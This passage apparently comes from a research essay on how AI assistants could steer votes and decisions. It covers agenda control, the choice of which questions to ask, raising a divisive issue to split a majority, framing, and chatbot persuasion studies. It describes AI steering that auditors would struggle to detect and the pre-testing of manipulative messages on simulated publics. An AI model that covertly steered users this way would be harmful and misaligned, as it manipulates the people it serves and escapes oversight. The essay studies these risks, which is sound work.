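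No series of questions could lead her to the sale or the park. Banchio and colleagues prove that a user never ends up with an option she values below the average of the whole list, which here is 5.25. But an assistant that knew her ratings could lead her to whichever of the other options it preferred with a single question.

An assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes has much less power. If it always starts by recommending its favourite option, some users will reject that option. Removing an unpopular option raises the average of the rest, so the assistant's second favourite may then fall below the average and be rejected too. In the worst case, a fixed order gets the assistant almost none of what it could have had. Choosing the first recommendation at random, with the right probabilities, guarantees it at least 1/(n−1) of what a fully informed assistant would get, where n is the number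 of options. That is half with three options and a ninth with ten.

A footnote in the paper describes it as a "theoretical exercise", and the assistant's aims in the model need not be selfish (they could include safety or a balanced range of sources). The user in the model is also unusually passive, whereas a resident who arrives wanting the school would answer "something else" until it came up. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio points out that the final decision remains with the user. He also argues that an assistant has to vary the order of its questions to work on users whose tastes it doesn't know. If so, an assistant that steers users effectively would order its questions differently in each conversation, and an auditor would need to compare many conversations to detect the steering.

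Assistants also exercise discretion when they choose what not to ask. In an experiment described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people sought advice on decisions with three parts. In one condition, the assistant asked about two of the parts, and each question offered two choices with a benefit and a drawback. Its advice on those parts followed the person's answers. For the third part, the researchers picked one of the two choices at random, and the advice followed that. Outside the laboratory, the assistant would make that choice itself.

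*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a case where the model GPT-5.2 asked one round of questions and the user said they were open or flexible on most of the remaining points. The model took this as permission to stop asking and moved on with several of them unsettled. It had no evident aim, but a user who says "I'm flexible" to a developer-directed assistant has handed over those choices. Chatbots that keep recommending the same two parties to voters with different views similarly narrow the choice.

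Groups are harder to move, judging from the experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, in which an AI facilitator encouraged more balanced discussion. The researchers randomly divided 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision-makers, and gave every group ten minutes to pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as plus one and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to each member, and a group could discover that Eldoron was better only by pooling what its members knew.

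Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking them to share information, and some had a human facilitator. In the remaining 70 groups, GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds and replied when members addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. These groups brought up about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unaided groups.

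The decisions barely changed. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. If groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator would have chosen Eldoron. Their choices were more closely associated with what they had heard about Myloria, the city everyone had liked at the start. This suggests that influence over a discussion doesn't easily lead to influence over its result, at least when members arrive with a favourite.

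The experiment didn't test steering, however. The researchers fixed the list of cities, gave the facilitator no facts about them and told it to act neutrally. Its role was limited to what they call process interventions, such as keeping time or drawing people out, and excluded content interventions, such as recommending an option. A facilitator with this role could still steer a group by choosing whom to call on. In the experiment, 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages, and some of the facts were known to only one person. A facilitator set to favour Cragnio could have called mainly on members who held favourable facts about it. Running the same task with such a facilitator, and with another free to drop a city from the list, would show whether either could change the groups' choices.

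## How raising a new issue can split a majority

A facilitator who can't drop an option or reorder the votes may still change the outcome by changing what the discussion is about. Riker thought that losing politicians often become winners this way. The losing side raises a second issue on which the winners disagree, and some of the winners change sides. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) describes how Riker's "heresthetic politicians" create coalitions by pushing new issues to the front and breaking up the old coalitions.

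Suppose the town's ballot has only two options, reopening the school (X) and selling the site to a developer (Y). Of 100 voters, 60 think the school is the better use of the building and 40 prefer the sale. Then somebody asks about traffic. Most voters think the option they already prefer would also be better for the roads. But 20 of the school's 60 supporters worry about the school run and think the sale would be better for traffic, while 5 of the sale's 40 supporters expect the new homes to bring more cars than a school would.

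| Voters | Better use of the building | Better for traffic | Vote if use weighs more | Vote if traffic weighs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | School | School | School | School |
| 20 | School | Sale | School | Sale |
| 5 | Sale | School | Sale | School |
| 35 | Sale | Sale | Sale | Sale |
| Result | | | School, 60 to 40 | Sale, 55 to 45 |

For simplicity, suppose each voter feels equally strongly about both matters, so she follows whichever has more weight for her. Once traffic has more than half the weight for every voter, the sale wins by 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed her mind about the use of the building or about traffic. There are only two options, so the manoeuvre doesn't depend on a majority cycle.

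If the two smaller numbers are swapped, so that only 5 of the school's supporters prefer the sale on traffic and 20 of the sale's supporters prefer the school, the plan fails and the school wins by 75 to 25. The sale gets its original 40 votes, plus those it gains from the majority, minus those it loses from its own side. It wins only if it gains at least 11 more than it loses.

In practice only some voters would start to care mainly about traffic. If a third of each group did, the sale would get about 45 votes and still lose; to win, it would need more than two thirds. If the school led by only 52 to 48, and the sale could gain 20 votes and lose 5 as before, about one voter in seven would be enough.

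A poll on traffic alone would show 55 people on the sale's side, and if everyone voted on traffic, a steerer would need no other information. But those 55 could be 50 of the school's supporters and only 5 of the sale's. If traffic then became the main concern for all of the sale's supporters but only half of the school's, the sale would get 30 votes, compared with 45 under the overlap in the table. To judge the risk, the steerer therefore has to know how opinions on the two issues overlap, and preferably who is likely to vote on the new one.

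### Lincoln at Freeport

One story in Riker's *The art of political manipulation* is about Abraham Lincoln's debates with Stephen Douglas in 1858, when they were competing for a US Senate seat in Illinois. Douglas, a Democrat, held that the settlers of each western territory should decide whether to allow slavery. The Supreme Court had undermined this position a year earlier in the Dred Scott case by ruling that Congress couldn't ban slavery from the territories. At Freeport in August, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could still lawfully exclude slavery.

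In Riker's account, the question was a trap. If Douglas said no, he would offend voters in Illinois and might lose the Senate race. If he said yes, he would offend southern Democrats, whose support he would need to become president in 1860. Douglas said yes, explaining that settlers could decline to pass the local laws that slavery depended on. He kept his Senate seat. Two years later the Democrats split, and Lincoln became president.

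Riker saw the exchange as part of a much longer effort to split the Democrats. According to the summary of his account in Mackie (2009), *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, the Democratic leadership had kept slavery out of national politics since the Missouri Compromise of 1820, so the main contest was an economic one between a farming coalition and a commercial coalition. The northern wing of the weaker party, the Whigs, looked for an issue that would divide the Democrats. Its first attempt was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico, and its last and most successful was Lincoln's election. In the example of the town's vote, the economy corresponds to the use of the building and slavery to the traffic.

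Some later events fit this account. We're History's *Democracy or Slavery?* notes that John Breckinridge, the other Democratic faction's candidate in 1860, ran on a platform that directly rebuked Douglas's Freeport answer. *Crisis of the House Divided* credits Lincoln with forcing Douglas into a position that caused a new and more disastrous split in the Democratic Party.

However, the timing of the Democratic split counts against Riker's account. Burlingame's *Abraham Lincoln* lists the split among the handicaps Douglas already had as the campaign began. Douglas had broken with the Democratic president, James Buchanan, over a proslavery constitution for Kansas. Woods (2020), in *Lincoln and Douglas–and Breese?*, likewise finds the party's deepest rift in the quarrels between northern and southern Democrats in Congress. Douglas also told the crowd at Freeport that Lincoln had heard him answer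 the same question a hundred times. If so, southern Democrats could have learned his view without Lincoln's help.

### Mackie's objections

The chapter that summarises Riker's story is from Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003), an attack on Riker's view that voting results are arbitrary. According to Dowding, eight of the book's 18 chapters argue that manipulation rarely happens in real politics. Mackie examined the roughly one dozen historical cases that Riker and his followers had offered, and argued for each that the manipulation did not take place or that the evidence for it was very weak. He accepted that politicians may try to manipulate votes, but claimed that nobody had shown them succeeding, because professional politicians are too canny to be fooled.

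Riker's analysis of the 1860 election depends on his guess about how voters would have ranked the four candidates, since no one polled them. His estimates produced a majority cycle among Lincoln, Douglas and John Bell, the candidate of the more moderate South. The blog post *1860 and Electoral Systems* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2008) explains Mackie's objection that the cycle exists only if Bell was the second choice of 75% of Lincoln's voters, although Bell won roughly 2% of the vote in the states Lincoln carried. Without that assumption, Douglas beats each of the others.

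Mackie himself attributes the result to the electoral system. In *Antebellum politics concluded* (Mackie, 2009), he reports that five other voting rules, including pairwise comparison and a runoff, would all have chosen Douglas. Lincoln won with 40% of the popular vote because plurality ballots don't record second choices and because Douglas's votes in the states Lincoln carried didn't count against him in the electoral college. Lincoln had majorities in enough states to be elected even if all his opponents had united behind one candidate.

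Saunders (2005) replied that the main point of Riker's story holds even without the cycle, since Lincoln still won without being the Condorcet winner. Saunders is right about the result, but it doesn't show that a manoeuvre produced it. Saunders also cites the political scientist Iain McLean, who observed that evidence can disprove Riker's historical stories, and has disproved some, but can never confirm one. A politician who raises slavery because he hates it leaves much the same record as one who raises it to divide his opponents.

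The arithmetic of the 100 voters still holds, because it doesn't depend on any historical case. It also seems safe to say that slavery broke up coalitions that economic questions had held together. Riker's claim that clever individuals planned the break has much less support, and the evidence that one question at Freeport caused it is weak. Mackie's confidence in canny politicians may not apply to the town meeting, where the residents aren't professionals and may have nobody watching for such moves on their behalf. But his argument gives no reason to think the moves would usually work there either.

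Mackie also pointed out a tension in Riker's position. Riker held that votes can't reveal what people really want, yet a manipulator needs a good idea of how preferences are distributed. An AI system trying to raise a divisive issue would need the same knowledge.

### Could an AI find the issue?

Many of the residents' comments probably mention more than one concern, so the clerk's assistant could start by counting how many supporters of the school also complain about traffic. The count would be rough, because people who write to the council aren't typical of those who vote, and residents who don't mention traffic may still be concerned about it.

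A system without such records could try to simulate the public. Researchers do this by telling a language model to answer survey questions as a particular person, for example a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, and repeating this with many invented or real profiles. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared the simulated answers with those of real people in three US surveys.

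The simulated people were too consistent. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real respondents, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. The newest commercial model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme. These errors matter for a steerer because simulations of this sort contain too few of the people who decide the town's vote, those who agree with their own side on one issue and disagree with it on another.

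Correcting the totals doesn't solve the problem. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the real totals for each question, but on one survey the correlations between issues were still 1.5 times too high for one model and 2.4 times for another. A simulated town with the right totals but the greatest possible overlap would show 15 of the school's supporters siding with the sale on traffic and none of the sale's supporters siding with the school. The net gain of 15 would be correct, but the steerer wouldn't see the five people it stood to lose.

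The researchers reduced the error by giving each simulated person a few stable departures from the party line. With Qwen3.8-27B on one survey, the correlations fell to 1.1 times the human level, about the same ratio the researchers found between two groups of real people. But they chose the departures at random, so the method produces a realistic number of dissenters but doesn't show what real dissenters think. It also requires the name of each issue in advance and real poll results to adjust the answers, and someone looking for an issue that no pollster has asked about would have neither.

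### Reactions to a frame

Bang and colleagues also tested reactions to messages by repeating an experiment by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo with simulated respondents. In the original, people saw a news-style frame about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and rated federal spending in five areas, for a total of 20 combinations of frame and spending area. Bang and colleagues simulated 400 respondents for each frame.

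The simulated respondents based on Qwen3.8-27B matched the human pattern well, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 20 measurements (1 would be a perfect match), but they reacted far too strongly. On average, a frame moved real people's views about its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary spread of opinion, and moved the simulated people's views by 0.64. With Gemma, another open model, the correlation was only 0.59 and the shift was 0.45. With the improved personas, the shifts fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.31 for Gemma, still more than three times the human shift.

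The 0.85 may be less impressive than it sounds. A simulator would probably get part of the pattern right if it predicted only that a message about crime affects views on crime spending more than views on other spending. The experiment also measured what people thought of spending on each topic, while a steerer would want to know whether hearing about crime made it the issue people voted on.

Still, a simulation that gets the sizes of the effects wrong can be useful if it ranks them correctly. Suppose a steerer tests three frames, and the simulated shifts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations, while the real ones would be 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The steerer would still choose the best frame. It could then try that frame on a small number of real people, find that the simulation exaggerates about sixfold, and correct the other estimates without testing them. Bang and colleagues warn that simulated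 publics could help people "pre-test manipulative messages at scale".

The sizes of the effects matter when the steerer has to decide whether to act at all. If it needed a shift of 0.2 to win the vote, all three frames would look strong enough in the simulation, although none was. This error is minor if a failed attempt does no harm, but it could be serious if failure would alert opponents or, as with the reversed numbers above, drive away the steerer's own supporters. The correction also works only if the simulation exaggerates every frame's effect by about the same factor.

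*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of opinion change that casts doubt on whether models get the order right. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion.

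The models' rankings of the comments had almost no relation to those of the people they were simulating, with rank correlations from −0.04 to 0.02. This may be partly because the participants disagreed so much that the 27 comments had similar average ranks, which left little to predict. Someone steering a crowd usually needs to know what will convince the crowd, not a given individual, and a few more clearly strong or weak comments might have tested that more fairly.

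The errors in size also differed from those in the framing experiment. Simulated participants changed their opinions more often than real ones, but real participants who changed tended to move further. A steerer therefore couldn't use one correction for every kind of message. The wording of a topic also caused errors. Among participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the statement favoured it and by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real participants' support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

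When the models also had to guess people's starting opinions, all six got the final opinions wrong. When given the real starting opinions, five of the six showed no overall bias towards one side, although they still made many errors about individuals. This suggests that a system with access to a town's comments, or to a record of what its users have told it, would have a considerable advantage over one working from census data and personality types.

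Researchers would need a separate test of whether a model can choose an issue strategically. They could take a survey that covers a dozen issues, tell the model that its side is losing on one of them, and ask which of the others it would raise. They could use the survey answers to check which issue divides the majority most, then run the debate with real voters to compare the model's issue with one picked at random. A simple program could find the best issue from the survey answers, so the model should see the answers on only some of the issues. This would test whether it can also pick well among the rest, where the program would have no data to use.

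## Changing what people weigh compared with changing their minds by argument

A steerer that has found an issue that divides the majority still has to make voters care about it. It could instead argue openly for the outcome it wants without raising the issue. Researchers have measured how much each approach influences people, using short messages written by humans and, more recently, conversations with AI systems.

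Much of this research starts from a simple model in which an attitude is the sum of a person's evaluations, each multiplied by a weight. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, use a version of it that can be written out like this:

A = (c₁ × w₁) + (c₂ × w₂) + …

Here A is someone's overall attitude to a proposal. Each c is how good or bad she thinks the proposal is on one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts for her. One example is a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally. Someone who values free speech and dislikes disorder has one reason to allow it and one to forbid it, and her attitude depends on which counts for more. A 1997 experiment found that people supported such a rally more when they read about it as a matter of free speech than as a matter of public order.

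Suppose a resident of the town thinks that selling the school site would be good for the economy, which she scores at +0.6, and bad for the environment, which she scores at −0.4. If she weighs the two equally, her attitude to the sale is +0.1, so she is slightly in favour.

| | Economic evaluation | Economic weight | Environmental evaluation | Environmental weight | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
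| At the start | +0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| After a leaflet about the site's old trees | +0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| After a report that the sale would raise little money | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

She learns nothing new from the leaflet, but it makes her think more about the environment, and she ends up slightly against the sale. This is a salience effect, a change in judgement that happens because a consideration gets more or less weight. The report about the money has an argument effect, a change in judgement that happens because someone's beliefs or evaluations have changed. This can happen without anyone making an argument. If an assistant's summary includes the low price but omits the jobs that the new homes would bring, and she believes it, her economic evaluation drops just as it would after a speech against the sale.

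A poll that asked only whether she supported the sale would get the same answer after the leaflet as after the report. But the difference matters to anyone trying to undo the influence, because the council can correct the report's figures if they are wrong, while the leaflet makes no false claim to correct.

### Telling the two effects apart

People are often poor judges of what influenced them, so the ratings and weights they report when asked directly may be unreliable. In an experiment from the 1970s, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but hardly any gave the words as a reason.

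Researchers can instead infer the weights from how attitudes differ between people. Suppose two residents agree about the environment, but one scores the economic case 0.2 higher. With equal weights, their attitudes to the sale differ by 0.1. If the leaflet cuts the weight on the economy to 0.3 for both, the gap falls to 0.06. If the report instead lowers both economic scores by the same amount, the gap stays at 0.1. A salience effect therefore changes how closely attitudes follow evaluations, while an argument effect changes the evaluations themselves.

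This method can mislead if people adjust their evaluations to fit an attitude they already hold. Political scientists use the word "priming" for a salience effect on how people judge politicians. The usual evidence for it is that voters' opinions on an issue, such as pensions, match their choice of candidate more closely after a campaign has focused on that issue. In *Follow the Leader?* (2013), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same voters several times to argue that much of this closer match has another cause. Voters learn from the campaign where the candidates stand, and many then adopt the position of the candidate they already prefer. Their opinions and votes match better, although they give pensions no more weight than before.

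If Lenz is right, people who raise a new issue to steer a vote will often gain less than they hoped. In the town's vote, the sale could win only by attracting the 20 school supporters who thought selling would be better for traffic. Once everyone was talking about traffic, some of those 20 might decide that the school run wouldn't be so bad and keep supporting the school.

### What frames do to people

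Researchers can also try to control what a message contains. Hopkins and Mummolo wrote four short arguments that most Americans would have heard before, so that they would change which considerations people used and add few new ones. Each was attributed to an unnamed US senator, who called for action before anyone got hurt in the arguments about terrorism and crime, and said the federal government wasn't up to the job in those about health care and economic stimulus. Bang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with simulated people.

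In December 2011, 3,318 American adults took part in the study. A quarter of them read no argument. The others read one, said whether it was convincing, and gave their views on federal spending in two areas. This group then read another argument and gave their views on three more areas. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Argument about | Shift on the same issue (points) | Shift on the most similar issue (points) |
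|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 4.0 | 0.4 (crime) |
| Crime | 1.7 | 3.0 (terrorism) |
| Health care | 2.2 | 2.7 (stimulus) |
| Economic stimulus | 5.5 | 0.8 (health care) |

Only the terrorism and stimulus arguments had effects on their own issues that the researchers could clearly distinguish from chance. The four shifts ranged from about 0.08 to 0.17 standard deviations of opinion on each issue. Effects on less similar issues were mostly close to zero, and no argument moved views on aid to the poor by more than 1.2 points. A steerer would therefore have to frame each issue separately.

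Hopkins and Mummolo also take the narrowness of the effects as evidence that the arguments didn't work by reminding people of their party, since that should have shifted views on every partisan issue. But it doesn't rule out learning, because a reader who learned a new fact about terrorism would also have changed her views on terrorism spending and little else. The messages were also explicit arguments, and readers had to judge whether they were convincing, which the researchers hoped would strengthen their reactions. The figures therefore probably overstate what emphasis alone can do on issues this familiar.

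Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found larger, medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. By convention, medium means about half a standard deviation, several times what Hopkins and Mummolo found. Part of the gap may arise because many experiments compare two opposing frames, as in the Klan rally case, so the difference between the groups combines two shifts. Hopkins and Mummolo add that many recent experiments used issues that get little public attention. The future of an empty school is more like those issues than like terrorism, so the larger figure may be the better guide for the town.

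It may still overstate the effect on the vote, because Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had a negligible effect on behaviour. They also found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames.

Some of the effects these experiments measured may have come from new information rather than emphasis. A message that stresses the trees on the school site will tell some residents about the trees for the first time. In a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued that earlier studies had mixed emphasis with information, and that information has the larger effect. Other scholars cite the paper under two subtitles, one in which information "not" emphasis changes opinions and another in which information does so "more than" emphasis. The weaker claim seems safer. Slothuus had found in an earlier experiment, reported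 in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, that framing worked through different psychological processes in different people, depending partly on how politically aware they were.

The two effects also last for different lengths of time, which suggests that they are distinct. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock predicted that the effect of a message that only brings a consideration to mind would fade quickly, and that the effect of new information would last longer. Across 18 experiments that questioned the same people again later, about half of the average effect remained after ten days, and the effects of information treatments lasted longer than those of framing treatments.

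When people already have strong views, a frame may not push them in the intended direction. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames by moving closer to the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. This was especially common among voters who knew little about politics and sided with the party best known for the issue.

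### What AI systems achieve by arguing

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published experiments in which researchers instructed chatbots to change people's minds in conversation. According to an AFP report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US presidential election. In Canada and Poland in 2025, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed their stated voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Senior author David Rand cautioned that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes.

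The participants knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and offer evidence, and chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand thought the models were probably reproducing a pattern in their training data.

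*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, was the larger of the two, testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. The gains came from getting models to bring more information into the conversation, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In terms of weights and evaluations, these chatbots mainly changed what people believed, sometimes to something false.

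Campaigns' existing methods are a useful comparison for judging whether such effects are large. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned some people to talk with a chatbot that favoured lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and others to watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds with the same aim. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

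For an argument against a higher minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. That comparison is weaker, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page and the researchers had to estimate its effect from an earlier experiment. In both cases, people also spent far more time with the chatbot. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, so part of its lead over the video may reflect a longer message.

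The hardest test so far compared AI systems with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

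| Persuader | Shift compared with a chat about something non-political (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI. Coached debaters practised against the system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but any improvement was small enough to be due to chance. A typical AI reply was 294 words long and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

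The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

Chen and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly. When told to persuade with information, Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no measurable association with how far people moved, while urging them to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest. Neither team randomly varied the number of claims on its own, so neither result shows which words change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues did randomly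 limit the length and speed of the AI's replies. Their results are good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on quantity, whether of claims or of something else that comes with more text.

This is a significant restriction for agenda control. A ballot paper has room for perhaps a line about each option, and a committee summary may have room for a paragraph. An AI system drafting either one can't fit in 37 claims, so it would lose most of its advantage over a human persuader and have about as much influence as a skilled human clerk.

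Unlike the framing effects in the meta-analysis, the AI's effects extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects on opinion faded, however. In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

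### Influence without open advocacy

These chatbots had instructions to persuade, but a group at Yale tested what happens when nobody gives such instructions and the information is accurate. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the researchers asked 1,912 people to read about two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded better representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some read summaries that OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote by default, and others read the corresponding Wikipedia entries. Those who read the default summaries then expressed more liberal opinions about the events.

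Other participants read summaries that the researchers had told GPT-4o to slant. The liberal version moved opinions in a liberal direction among people of all political leanings. The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on readers who were already conservative. Daniel Karell, the senior author, called the effects modest and described them as a move from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal. The university's announcement gives no figures, so the effects can't be compared precisely with the chatbot results.

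The researchers attribute the default slant to subtle differences in how the model framed the events. That may be right, but a summary and an encyclopedia entry also differ in which facts they include. Few people know much about a strike in 1919, so a reader's opinion may rest largely on what she has just read. If so, the summaries changed her evaluations instead of her weights, and even accurate summaries could do this, because a writer can choose which true facts to include.

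*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an August 2026 preprint, tested that kind of selection more directly in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Many Americans have never used this system. Participants saw AI search results that contained information either for or against it, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. Comparing the four combinations separates the effect of the information from that of the flattery. The one-sided information had a strong effect on attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

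People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by the slant and the flattery, while those who tended to assume that machines are objective were more affected by the slant. People who already trusted AI were less affected by the slant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust makes people accept slanted information. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and its summary gives no figures for the effects. It also compared opposite slants with each other, so, as with opposing frames, the gap would overstate the effect of either slant compared with balanced results.

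Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use the same company's models, the company can influence the outcome by choosing which positions its models will argue for. It wouldn't need to slant the information. An assistant that wrote good speeches for the office conversion and the sale, but declined to write one for reopening the school, would be using its persuasive ability to control the agenda.

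### Comparing the sizes

The fairest comparison is among studies that report an average shift on a 100-point scale, measured right after people read a message or finished a conversation.

| Source | What people saw | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Mummolo | A paragraph with a familiar argument | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| AFP, in Vanguard | A conversation with a partisan chatbot, United States | almost 4 |
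| AFP, in Vanguard | A conversation with a partisan chatbot, Canada and Poland | up to 10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with an elite debater | 8.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with an AI told to persuade | about 13 to 14 |

Chen and colleagues' figures don't belong in this table because they count how many people support a policy. A participant who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as a complete change, so a small shift in opinion can look much larger.

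For the same reason, the 20 points they found for immigration don't mean that their chatbots were more persuasive than those that moved people by 13 points. The historical summaries and the ranked-choice results can't go in the table either, since neither source gives the size of its effect.

The effects can also be compared with the ordinary spread of opinion. In Hopkins and Mummolo's survey, the standard deviation was between 21 and 33 points, depending on the issue. If opinions in the expert-persuader study varied about as much, a shift of 13 points would be 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is roughly two and a half to three and a half times the largest effect Hopkins and Mummolo found, but close to the medium-sized effects in the meta-analysis. Hopkins and Mummolo's lower estimate is a better starting point for a single frame against no frame, at least on well-known issues, because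 the experiments in the meta-analysis often compare opposing frames. Someone who relied on the meta-analysis instead could conclude that a good frame shifts opinion as much as a long conversation with an AI.

The comparison is complicated by how much people read. Hopkins and Mummolo's paragraph about terrorism moved people 4 points in under 80 words, while the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study moved them 14 points with roughly 1,900 words per conversation. Per word, the paragraph was about seven times as effective. But the early words of any message probably produce most of its effect, since the coached debaters moved people 9.7 points with fewer than 300 words. The paragraph was also itself an argument, so it can't show that emphasis is more efficient than argument.

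Per exposure, the evidence doesn't support the claim that framing is more effective than open persuasion. A conversation that argues for an outcome moves people further than a paragraph that changes the emphasis, its effect lasts longer in most comparisons, and it has changed what people do with their money. No experiment described here directly compared a frame with an open argument for the same outcome, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

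Framing could still have a larger total effect than argument because it can reach more people. Suppose the wording of the town's ballot moves every voter by 3 points towards the sale, and a chatbot moves each person who talks to it by 13. The chatbot would have to talk to about 23% of the voters to produce the same average shift. The conversations in the expert-persuader study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for influencing a large public.

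The ballot also has an advantage in timing. A salience effect may fade within days, but this hardly matters if people read the frame just before they choose. If the chatbot had talked to every voter six months earlier, its remaining effect might be about 2 points, compared with 3 from the ballot. But the 3 points are an assumption taken from arguments about national spending, and a line on a ballot might have a much smaller effect.

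The other supposed advantage of framing is that people resist open persuasion but not frames. The AI experiments give little support to the claim that people resist open persuasion. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Outside a paid study, people can resist more easily by closing the chat, but they are less likely to stop reading a summary they asked for or a ballot they need to vote.

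People don't accept every frame, either. The Swiss voters moved towards their own parties, and most readers of the conservative history summaries didn't move measurably. Frames and selective summaries seem to have the most influence when people know little about the subject and haven't taken a side, as in many local decisions but few national elections.

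## Whether people notice the steering and whether warnings help

A resident can discount a slanted summary only if she realises it is slanted. Much of the evidence on how often people notice slant comes from studies of search engines. A search ranking works somewhat like an agenda, because it can steer people by putting some pages first while leaving every page available.

### Search rankings

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on biased search rankings, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), Epstein's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates in a real election and said which they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that returned 30 real web pages over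 five screens. One group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. Everyone could open every page. The biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, probably because people rarely look far down a list. The paper cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which half went to the first two results.

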